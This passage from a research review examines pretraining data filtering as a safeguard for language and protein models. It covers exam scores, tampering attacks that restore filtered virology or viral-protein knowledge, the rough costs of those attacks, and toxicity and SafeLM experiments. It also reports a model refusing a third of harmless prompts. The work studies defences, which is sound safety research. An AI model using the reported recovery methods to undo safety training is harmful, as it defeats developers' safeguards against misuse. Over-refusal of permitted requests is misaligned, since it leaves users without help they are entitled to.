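| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 |

On the cloze test, every filtered model scored within two points of guessing. On the multiple-choice version, the same models kept half or more of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Filtering therefore appears to have removed nearly all of the knowledge by the first test, but only about half by the second. The cloze result may be closer to the truth, because a model that sees all four options can rule some out using ordinary biology or cues that survived the repair. But a low cloze score doesn't prove that a model knows nothing, because the cloze test is also harder. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72 percent on the full exam but only 46 percent on the cloze test.

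The full exam gives the fairest comparison with Anthropic's result, since Chen and colleagues didn't repair theirs. On all 1,273 questions, the model trained on blocklist-filtered data scored 39.9 percent and the unfiltered model scored 52.8, so filtering removed 46 percent of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. In Anthropic's experiment, it removed 33 percent. The filters, corpora and models differ in so many ways that this gap is weak evidence of which filter is better, and neither study reports how the effect changes with model size.

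O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether their filtered model scored low only because it was unused to multiple-choice questions. They gave the filtered and unfiltered models extra training on nearly 99,000 such questions from other subjects, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both models improved by about two points on the 868 questions, and the gap stayed at about ten points. The filtered model's low score therefore seems to reflect missing knowledge.

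### How much the classifier contributed

For both filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' main experiments (the second and third rows of the table), the blocklist alone filtered the 500 billion tokens of pretraining text, removing 8.4 percent of the documents. A classifier filtered data for only one of the two models, and only in the annealing stage, which was a tenth as long. There it removed about half of the documents the blocklist had flagged and let the rest back in. Most of the paper's evidence, including its tests of tampering, is therefore about removing documents that contain certain words, although the abstract credits the results to a multi-stage pipeline.

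An appendix partly fills this gap with results for the model in the fourth row, for which the full cascade filtered the data in both stages of training. It averaged 30.5 percent on the two repaired exams, against 29.9 for the model trained on text filtered by the blocklist alone and 39.7 for the one trained on unfiltered text. The cascade suppressed the knowledge almost as well as the blocklist alone, and its model did slightly better on MMLU. Using the classifier only on the annealing text lowered the filter's computation only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.61 percent of that used in training.

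The classifier in this design returns harmless documents that the blocklist flagged to the corpus, which improved MMLU scores by at most about 1.5 points. The paper lists one model for each setting, so differences of that size could be chance. None of the models was trained on data filtered by a classifier alone. The blocklist was effective because virology has a technical vocabulary that rarely appears elsewhere. It would do much worse on a subject that people discuss in everyday words. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise knowledge of this kind than for general tendencies such as toxicity.

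They also released a model for which they raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5, so that the cascade removed only 0.94 percent of pretraining documents. If this model scored nearly as low on dangerous knowledge as the other filtered models, it would show that a precise classifier can replace a crude list while removing a ninth as much text. The paper's table of benchmark results doesn't include the model, but anyone can download it and test it.

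At the lower threshold, the filter made some odd mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues print a small random sample of the annealing documents that both stages flagged. The sample includes a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a programmer's question about protecting compiled code from reverse engineering, and a set of French translation exercises, one of which mentions drought monitoring. The classifier was trained only on English, which may explain why it flagged the French exercises.

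O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on the real corpus, because labelling enough documents would have been too much work, and they acknowledge that it is probably low. They infer high recall from the low exam scores, which is reasonable for the knowledge the exam tests. Still, removing a twelfth of all documents, many of them harmless, lowered the MMLU score by less than two points. Developers of general-purpose models might accept that loss. A developer whose users work in medicine would want to know more about the effect on biology, because O'Brien and colleagues report no apparent loss of ability only for other subjects.

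### Resistance to further training

Filtering is especially attractive for open-weight models, because a little further training undoes most safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Those safeguards usually train a model not to use dangerous knowledge that remains in its weights. If filtering has kept the knowledge out of the weights, an attacker has to train the model on it from scratch.

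O'Brien and colleagues put this to a demanding test by training their models on the scientific papers that the WMDP team had used to write its questions. They trained for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models improved but still scored well below the unfiltered model.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which alters a trained model to scramble its internal processing whenever a forbidden subject comes up. Before any tampering, the two methods worked about equally well. But circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when they trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, without trying to restore the dangerous biology knowledge. The filtered models' scores did not change. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore remove circuit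 breaking by accident, but is unlikely to undo filtering that way.

In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues also tried training on documents that their own filter had removed. They used about 150 million tokens from the 80,000 annealing documents that the classifier had scored highest. This restored less knowledge than the same amount of text from the WMDP papers, which suggests that even the highest-scoring documents held less relevant knowledge than papers chosen by experts. The researchers caution that an attacker who had everything the filter removed would probably do better.

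The attack used 300 million tokens, less than 1 percent of the roughly 42 billion removed from pretraining if the removed documents were of average length. It took about 34 GPU-hours, while training one of the models took more than 15,000. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run a few hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra expense. They argue that the real obstacle would be obtaining good training text, noting that the WMDP datasets and exams cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. That sum is a rough guide because it also paid for writing exam questions, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to collect than a harmless proxy. O'Brien and colleagues leave open whether 300 million tokens is a lot.

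*DETER*, which tested filtering on medical knowledge, offers some independent support for the comparison with later safeguards. It likewise found that filtering resists further training better than methods that try to erase knowledge after pretraining. Resistance increased when a model of one billion parameters was also trained against some of the removed text. It then needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as after filtering alone to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Experiments with protein models are less encouraging, and UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering there as selective but not necessarily durable.

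O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen their filter by adding false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous papers with wrong facts, subtly in one version and to the point of near nonsense in another, and mixed the rewritten papers into the annealing data. Under attack, the models learned the real material slightly more slowly, as measured by multiple-choice questions. But training on the false papers often raised the models' WMDP scores.

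### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned in training if the fact is in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of the WMDP papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert working from memory and trivial for one who had the abstract. The filtered models lacked the knowledge to answer without the abstracts, but both they and the unfiltered model did well when the prompt included the right one.

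Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, because the method disrupts how the model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. The combination was also more robust than filtering alone when the prompt contained worked examples. But when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied the abstracts, none of the defences they tested worked. So no known defence of this kind stops an attacker who can both change the weights and give the model a search tool.

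O'Brien and colleagues played down the danger in a footnote, reasoning that a model adds little when people could easily find the information themselves. The lead author has since changed his mind. In a LessWrong post, O'Brien (2026) writes that he had based this view on the chatbots of summer 2025. AI agents that run his experiments around the clock help him a great deal, even though he can write code himself. He worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering, which he considers insufficient by itself for open-weight models.

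Filtering may still make a model worse at searching for dangerous knowledge. Human experts search more effectively in their own field than other people do, partly because they know which words to look for and which results to distrust. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that nobody seems to have tested this directly in large models by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model search tools and complex, realistic tasks. Such a test would be more useful than another exam because it would show whether filtering still matters once a model can look things up. The paper also lists as an unsolved problem how to build safeguards that withstand tampering and still work when dangerous knowledge is supplied to the model.

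The same limitation can be an advantage for a company that hosts its own model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train a model on filtered data and connect it to a database of sensitive research only when a trusted user, such as a vetted biologist, is logged in. This requires control over what the model can read, so it doesn't help a developer who releases the weights.

### Whether exam scores measure danger

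The most obvious objection to both experiments is that answering multiple-choice questions is very different from making a weapon. A person trying to make one would need help with planning, laboratory technique and experiments that fail for unclear reasons. A model that can recall the facts could still be no help with these tasks, while a model that lacks some of them could help if it reasons well and can read about them.

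O'Brien and colleagues largely accept the point. They write that WMDP-Bio does not measure dangerous abilities directly, since these may also depend on interpreting images and using tools. They defend the exam as a standardised measure of the factual knowledge a model has absorbed, and as suited to models like theirs, which have not been trained as assistants or agents.

This is a good defence of their narrower claim, that filtering keeps particular facts out of a model, but it doesn't show that a model with a low score is safe. The experiment with false papers casts some doubt even on the narrower claim. Training on text full of wrong biology often raised the models' scores, though it can't have taught them the right answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it made the models familiar enough with the field's vocabulary to guess better. If so, some of the drop caused by filtering could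 also be a loss of familiarity, which an attacker could restore with harmless text. However, training on general encyclopedia text didn't restore the lost performance, and the drop also appeared on the cloze test, which has no answer options to compare.

The models were also much weaker than those that worry governments. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on WMDP-Bio, when other open models of similar size already scored around 70. A reader who commented on O'Brien's LessWrong summary of the paper objected that a more capable model might work out the missing knowledge from ordinary chemistry and biology. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove the general knowledge too, or make the model worse at reasoning. Neither experiment can settle this, because their models could do little such reasoning. O'Brien now expects that aggressive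 filtering may work for a time but will become ineffective as models improve.

The best public evidence from a leading model concerns hacking rather than biology. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The company removed cybersecurity data from the training corpus and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns by trial and error. It wanted to keep the model's general programming skill.

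In Moonshot's own test, the model had to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment, a task much closer to real misuse than an exam. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the announcement, the filtered model scored 81 percent and a version without the safeguards scored 90.5 percent. The filtered model failed twice as often, but it still outperformed the company's previous model. O'Brien calls the results pretty weak.

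The smaller effect doesn't show that filtering fails in capable models. Hacking overlaps with ordinary programming far more than virology overlaps with the rest of the web, so Moonshot may have had to leave in much of the relevant text. The model could also have worked out techniques from its general knowledge of code, as the LessWrong reader feared. And because Moonshot filtered two stages of training at once, the 9.5 points can't be attributed to the pretraining filter alone. To separate these explanations, Moonshot would have to report how much text it removed and test a version with only the pretraining corpus filtered.

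## Training experiments that filter single tokens or protein sequences

O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist discarded a whole document if it contained two suspect terms, even if the rest was harmless. Rathi and Radford tried to lose less useful text by filtering single tokens. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, each on a compute-optimal amount of text. They aimed to remove medical knowledge while keeping other subjects, of which biology was the closest to medicine. They chose medicine because models this small learn too little about weapons for filtering to make a measurable difference. Their definition of medicine covered clinical knowledge such as symptoms, drugs and virology, but not public health, psychology or childcare.

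### Why a document is a coarse unit

Medical text is scattered across the web. Rathi and Radford's token classifier flagged medical tokens in about 77 percent of FineWeb-Edu documents, and 37 percent of documents were more than a tenth medical. Their document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore removes about as much non-medical text as medical text, and it misses any medical sentences in the documents it keeps.

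Those leftover sentences matter because models can learn from short passages. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents. A few of them quoted a sentence or two of French, and the model learned some basic French. A filter that removed every document containing any French would also have removed a lot of English text.

To compare token filtering with document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters on text filtered at thresholds that removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. When the two methods gave the same loss (average prediction error) on medical papers, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology papers.

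### How the tokens got their labels

People and language models can easily label a page as medical, but labelling every token in it is much harder. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that learns to represent a language model's internal activity at each token as a short list of active "features", chosen from thousands, and to reconstruct the activity from that list. Many features respond to a recognisable theme, such as references to health.

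They used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which descriptions were medical. They then discarded features whose descriptions fitted poorly, which left 600. They counted a token as medical if at least two of these features were more than four standard deviations above their average activation. Requiring two features kept out tokens from subjects such as biochemistry, which often activate one general health feature.

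The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the 600 features at all, and this repeated until no more tokens were labelled. Rathi and Radford included this step to filter whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". Without it, the filter would catch "catheter" but leave "insert the".

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken far too much compute, so its labels were distilled into a smaller classifier. The training set was 8.2 million tokens from 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic papers. The classifier was a linear layer on top of two purpose-built models, one reading forwards and the other backwards. It needs to read in both directions because the words that show whether a "virus" infects people or computers may come after it.

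On held-out web pages, the token classifier had an F1 score of 0.894, and a document classifier built on the same two models had 0.941. The token classifier still made the better filter, because classifying whole documents was an easier and less useful task. F1 scores were useful only for comparing classifiers of the same kind. When Rathi and Radford set several token classifiers to remove exactly 20 percent of tokens, those with higher F1 scores filtered more effectively. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had a less encouraging result when adding a classifier with a better F1 score ruined their filter.

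### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford tested both loss masking, which lets the model read medical tokens without learning to predict them, and removal, which also hides them behind a blank placeholder. They summarised the effect of each as a "compute slowdown":

slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

Here C_filtered is the compute used to train the filtered model, and C_unfiltered is the compute it would take to train a model on unfiltered text to the same loss on medical papers.

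For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30, meaning that the curve for unfiltered models reaches the same medical loss with one thirtieth of the computation. In this series, the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model, so computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. The square root of 30 is about 5.5, so the filtered model predicts medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters.

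Token removal gave a more than 7,000-fold slowdown. By the same arithmetic, the filtered model matches an unfiltered one with about 22 million parameters. But the smallest model in the series had 61 million, so the series could directly show a slowdown of at most about 900-fold. The 7,000 figure therefore seems to depend on extending the curve below the smallest model. It is good evidence that token removal suppressed medical prediction far more than document filtering did, but the exact factor is uncertain.

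Loss falls slowly as computation grows, so even a moderate difference in loss corresponds to an enormous difference in computation. A 7,000-fold difference in computation therefore doesn't mean that the model knows 7,000 times less medicine. Rathi and Radford also point out that loss is a somewhat unfair test, because masking acts directly on it. They therefore gave the largest models some further training and asked them questions.

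The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably change, except that token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology. The token-filtered models were also right far less often on open questions that people commonly search for. Rathi and Radford give the factor as 10 in one place and up to 20 in another. Document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, while the document-filtered model wrote about contaminated food.

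Delaying masking until 40 percent of the way through training also made the filter about ten times less effective in models of up to 521 million parameters. A developer who filters only the last, high-quality part of the corpus would presumably lose most of the benefit.

### Why the effect grows with the model

The slowdown increased with model size for both kinds of filtering. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend with document filtering in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They removed scientific papers on cybersecurity and nuclear physics, as well as code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language, but kept papers on virology. As the models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered ones widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. They trained only one model of each kind at the two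 largest sizes, so the trend is less certain there.

They suggest a plausible reason. A small model improves at physics papers mainly by learning grammar and common words, which it can pick up from any text. A larger model already knows those, so more of its further improvement comes from learning physics itself, which a filtered model can't learn elsewhere. On this account, larger filtered models fall further behind unfiltered models of the same size, even though they are no worse than smaller filtered models.

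The trend might reverse in models much larger than these. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses. A 5-billion-parameter model is tiny compared with the strongest open-weight models, such as the one whose training data Moonshot filtered for hacking.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Developers usually want a model to decline dangerous questions, but a model trained without data on a subject might not recognise dangerous questions about it. To check this, Rathi and Radford trained their largest chat models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both.

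The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused them slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model generalised badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The results were consistent across three repetitions of the refusal training, but these reused the same pretrained models, so they don't show how much the results would differ with a second pretraining run.

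Rathi and Radford think that the token-filtered model was learning to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than learning what medicine is. To check, they tested how well the internal activity of small filtered models could be used to distinguish text on neurology from text on infectious disease. The filtered models were almost as good as unfiltered ones at separating medical text from other text, but worse at separating the two branches of medicine.

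That is enough for a developer who wants a model to refuse a whole subject. It would be less useful for a developer who wants the model to explain the symptoms of nerve agent poisoning but not how to make the agent, because the filter could have left the model equally unfamiliar with both.

### Wrong labels and missed documents

Rathi and Radford's filter became much less effective when they randomly reversed some of their best token classifier's decisions. If the classifier's accuracy is a and the share reversed is r, the new error rate is

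error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

The first product is the share of decisions that were correct and stay unchanged, and the second is the share that were wrong and become correct when reversed. With an accuracy of 0.89, reversing 5 percent of the decisions raises the error rate from 11 to about 15 percent.

Additional errors did the most damage when the classifier was still good and mattered less once it was poor. A developer with a good classifier therefore still has a lot to gain by improving it.

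Rathi and Radford argue that a much stricter threshold and a larger model can compensate for a weak classifier. The stricter threshold removes nearly all of the medical text but only part of the rest, and a large model can learn the other subjects from what remains. But they tested strict thresholds only on models with up to 521 million parameters.

Coarse labels were a smaller problem than wrong ones. When Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole documents or sentences and every token inherited the label, the resulting token classifiers filtered only slightly worse, though the gap grew with model size. Coarse labels are therefore useful for subjects where no autoencoder has suitable features. A token classifier with 224 million parameters in each direction also outperformed the much smaller model whose labels it learned from, which the document classifiers had failed to do.

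Random reversals are a milder test than a real classifier's mistakes, because they let through only a little of every medical topic. A real classifier might miss everything written in slang or in another language, and a model could then learn that part of the subject properly. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a filter misses whole documents. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. Filtering worked well with perfect labels, but its effect shrank quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories got through.

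Roland and colleagues tested a much higher rate of misses by leaving half of their training data unlabelled and treating all of it as harmless, which gave the filter a recall of about one half. Their filtered 800-million-parameter models still predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had finished 85 percent of its training, so the filter removed very little of the ability. This result is more worrying than the one with random reversals for a rare and dangerous subject, where nobody knows the true recall.

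Both groups propose an alternative for such cases. During training, they direct what the model learns from labelled dangerous text into a small reserved part of the network, which they delete afterwards. Once that part has specialised, unlabelled text on the same subject seems to change mainly that part too. With half the data unlabelled, Roland and colleagues' version lowered the 85 percent figure to 60. The method makes training more complicated, and Shilov and colleagues estimate that their version slows the learning of general knowledge by 6 percent.

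### Removing viruses from protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, recorded in databases as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from these strings much as a language model learns from text, and biologists use such models to predict what a mutation will do or to design new proteins. The models could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. The developers of two well-known biological models, ESM3-open and Evo 2, therefore left viral sequences out of the training data.

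Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities tested this safeguard in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with the architecture of ESM-2, a widely used family that learns by filling in hidden amino acids. They trained each one on about 315 billion tokens, with one token per amino acid.

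The researchers chose which proteins to remove using a public database that records the organism each protein comes from, rather than a learned classifier. They defined four sets of different breadth. The narrowest, proteins from viruses that infect people, made up 0.11 percent of the 49.5 million sequences. The widest, 4.8 percent, included all viral proteins and any others that closely resembled them. The experiment therefore shows what filtering can do when the labels are much better than those a text classifier could provide.

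Filtering made every model worse at filling in viral proteins but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. The damage grew with model size, for the reason that Roland and colleagues suggest for language models. In a second test, the models ranked mutations by their likely effect, and the researchers scored how well the rankings agreed with laboratory measurements, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

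| Change in agreement from the 8-million to the 3-billion-parameter model | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all proteins | +0.196 | +0.232 |
| Trained without viral proteins | +0.071 | +0.231 |

The filtered models got nearly all of the benefit of greater size on non-viral proteins but only about a third of it on viral ones. The effect on mutation ranking was statistically clear only in the two largest models.

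The damage was also concentrated in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. They accounted for more than three quarters of the 3-billion-parameter model's loss of skill at filling in viral proteins. Filtering made almost no difference to performance on mutations in the influenza family, which worries biosecurity experts more than most. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering did the most damage to families on which the unfiltered model performed well. ESM-2 models are relatively poor at viral proteins in general, so there is less ability for a filter to remove.

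The researchers then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins that the filter had removed, as an attacker might. After 12 to 20 hours of training on one H100, a common AI chip, even the largest model could fill in viral proteins as well as its unfiltered counterpart. That much computing would cost $47 to $79. The model's average score on mutations recovered with about a third of that computing. The retrained model became slightly worse on other proteins, but this loss was small compared with what it had regained.

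An attacker may be able to restore some of the lost ability without viral data. When the researchers trained the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, its rankings of viral mutations improved, closing 63 percent of the original gap with the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one still performed worse. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* similarly reports that a simple linear classifier can extract some of the relevant signals from filtered biological models.

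Maiwald and colleagues trained one model per setting and stopped training well before the original ESM-2 developers did. The effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped, so longer training might have made the filter look stronger. Their tests measure the models' skill with viral proteins, and nobody has established how that skill translates into an ability to cause harm.

### How durable filtering is

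The protein result seems much less hopeful than O'Brien and colleagues' finding that a filtered language model withstood training on 300 million tokens of expert-chosen papers. One reason is that the two groups judged durability differently. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with safeguards added after pretraining, which usually fail much sooner. Maiwald and colleagues considered the cost of an attack, and they estimate that one run of O'Brien and colleagues' attack would also cost only about 50 dollars. The filtered models still performed below the unfiltered one after that attack, so a full recovery could cost more, but probably not enough to stop a determined attacker.

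Rathi and Radford also used the relative standard, comparing filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of a subject and is meant to leave the rest intact. In the largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as much training text as undoing RMU, and undoing loss masking 3 times as much. Document filtering was only 1.5 times as durable as RMU, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found for filtering over other safeguards.

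Such ratios can involve very little text. In a later paper, *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi repeated the medical test with models of up to one billion parameters. At the largest size, the document-filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers, and the token-filtered model needed 0.23 million. Processing that much text takes a few seconds on an H100. Applying RMU on top of document filtering raised the requirement only to 0.15 million. The document filter did not become more durable with size, since the model with 113 million parameters had needed 0.13 million tokens.

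The table compares the amounts of text in four experiments.

| Experiment | Parameters | Ability to recover | Training text needed after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DETER*, document filter | 1.03 billion | Predicting medical papers | 0.10 million tokens |
| *DETER*, token filter | 1.03 billion | Predicting medical papers | 0.23 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Predicting Wikipedia articles on biology | 85 to 92 million tokens |
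| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Answering exam questions on dangerous biology | Not recovered after 300 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Filling in viral proteins | 800 to 1,300 million tokens |

Of the filters that these attacks fully undid, the protein filter took the most training tokens to undo, yet Maiwald and colleagues say it isn't durable. At their prices, training on more than a billion tokens still cost less than 80 dollars because the model is small. Protein tokens and English tokens aren't equivalent, but the comparison shows that the amount of training needed to undo a filter isn't enough to judge whether it is durable.

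The choice of test probably explains much of the spread. The attacked models in *DETER* trained on medical papers, while the unfiltered model they had to match had learned from web pages. Some of their rapid recovery may therefore have come from learning how journal articles are written rather than from learning medicine, and knowing that style would not raise scores on an exam about specific facts. This explanation fits the protein results less well, because the unfiltered models had seen the viral sequences in pretraining and the attacked models also recovered at ranking mutations, a task they had not trained on directly.

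The type of model may matter as well. A protein model trained on millions of non-viral proteins has already learned a good deal about how amino acids fit together and may only need to adapt this to viruses, while a language model trained without any text about a laboratory method has to learn the facts one by one. Nobody has run the same attack and the same kind of test on both types of model, so this remains a guess.

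The clearest practical difference is access to data. Viral proteins are already sorted by family in a public database, and Maiwald and colleagues excluded the cost of collecting them from their estimate. To restore dangerous knowledge to a language model, an attacker must first find the right papers, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be harder than paying for the computing. Maiwald and colleagues suggest restricting access to the data as a further safeguard. In their 650-million-parameter models, removing some viral families did little harm to performance on the others, which suggests that a model needs proteins from a family to become good at it. But restricting access can protect only unpublished sequences.

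## Training experiments that remove toxic or harmful text

Filters for toxic or generally harmful text are mostly meant to change how a model behaves, for example whether it insults people or writes a scam email on request, whereas filters for virology or medicine are meant to limit what it knows. Almost any language model can write an insult, so the filter targets its propensity to do so. Developers also train models after pretraining to be polite and to refuse harmful requests. Researchers therefore have to test a filter both before and after that training, and the two tests can give opposite results.

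### Early toxicity filters

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) describes a widely used test in which a model completes each of 100,000 unfinished texts 25 times, and software checks whether any of the 25 completions is toxic. The researchers also tried filtering late in training. They gave GPT-2 an extra round of pretraining on about 150,000 non-toxic web documents, and trained another copy on toxic ones for comparison.

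Later work filtered the main training corpus and found drawbacks. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues reported that toxicity filters reduced toxic output but made models worse at handling the language of some marginalised groups. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Longpre and colleagues found that filtering training text for toxicity made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas.

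In 2023, Korbak and colleagues pretrained models of about 100 million parameters on text labelled with scores for human preferences, so that a user could later ask for the preferred kind of text. According to Maini and colleagues, these models produced less toxic text than models corrected by fine-tuning after pretraining.

### What deletion contributed to SafeLM

Maini and colleagues' main result for SafeLM is that the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with, fell from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. This drop reflects the combined effect of filtering, rewriting, refusal dialogues, moral lessons and warning tags. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on raw and treated versions of a corpus of educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. All the models then received nearly the same instruction tuning, which included examples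 of refusals.

The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, at three points. "SafeBeam" is the decoding method that discards continuations likely to lead to a warning tag.

| When tested | Raw data | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| After further training on school mathematics | 38.8 | 23.0 | 8.3 |

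Right after instruction tuning, all three versions refused nearly all harmful requests, so the choice of pretraining data hardly mattered. The differences returned when the researchers trained the models on GSM8K, a harmless set of math word problems. Safety pretraining slowed the resulting loss of safety but did not prevent it. Without SafeBeam, the rate of successful attacks on the safety-pretrained models rose from 0.7 to 23.0 percent, an increase too large to call marginal, as Maini and colleagues do.

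They also added the measures one at a time and tested each model after the mathematics training, which shows roughly how much each measure contributed.

| Training text | Attack success rate (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8 | |
| Only pages scored 0 for harm | 43.8 | +5.0 |
| With rewritten versions of pages scored 1 to 3 | 33.6 | −10.2 |
| With refusal dialogues based on pages scored 4 or 5 | 25.1 | −8.5 |
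| With moral education | 23.0 | −2.1 |
| With warning tags and SafeBeam | 8.3 | −14.7 |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Adding moral education texts helped a little. A language model made these by turning the refusal dialogues into articles about why the requests were harmful. The largest improvement came from putting harmful pages back into training with warnings attached. The effect of each measure might change if the researchers added them in a different order, but the whole improvement over raw data came from what they did with the flagged text after identifying it.

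Maini and colleagues explain the increase by saying that a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. Their filter was also so strict that it dropped even pages with mild profanity, and it wrongly flagged many harmless pages, so it removed a great deal of ordinary writing from the training data. A filter that removed only pages scored 4 or 5 might have had a different effect. The five-point difference could also partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

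The timing of the tags seems to matter more than the tags themselves. The attack success rate after mathematics training was about 30 percent when the researchers introduced the tags only during instruction tuning, and about 8 percent when the model had seen them throughout pretraining.

A model can also do well on attack tests by refusing too many requests. Maini and colleagues found that safety pretraining did not increase refusals on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. But in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder and colleagues tested the released SafeLM on two other sets of harmless prompts, and it refused 33.2 percent. When they applied their own instruction tuning to its base model, refusals fell to 17.3 percent and more attacks succeeded. Some of SafeLM's resistance to attacks therefore comes from its instruction tuning and its readiness to refuse.

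### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li and colleagues at Harvard (not the Microsoft researchers behind phi-1.5) added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of text from C4, about 20 billion tokens, plus enough posts from the forum 4chan to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent of the data. Because the amount of C4 was constant, no model did worse from having seen less clean text. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

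Their reason for expecting toxic data to help concerns how a model stores concepts. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as toxicity. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for concept i as

entanglement(i) = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

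Here vᵢ is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1, and the vⱼ are the directions for all the other concepts. A value of 0 means that the concept's direction doesn't overlap with any other, and a value of 1 means that it overlaps completely with another concept's direction. If the toxicity direction overlaps with the direction for informal speech, for example, pushing the model away from toxicity also pushes it away from informal speech.

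The researchers first tested the idea on a tiny model with four internal dimensions, which had to represent 12 patterns. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, the directions representing those patterns were highly entangled. Adding more examples of them reduced the entanglement to about the level of the other patterns.

In the larger models, the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each of the 384 attention heads, small components that pass information between tokens. Adding 25 percent 4chan posts to the training data raised the classifiers' average accuracy by only about one percentage point, but it increased the number of heads with unusually high accuracy, which are the most useful for correcting the model.

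To correct the models, Li and colleagues mainly used steering, which shifts the activity of 30 chosen heads away from toxicity as the model generates text. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives average toxicity, scored from 0 to 100 by Perspective API, on prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups.

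| Correction | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
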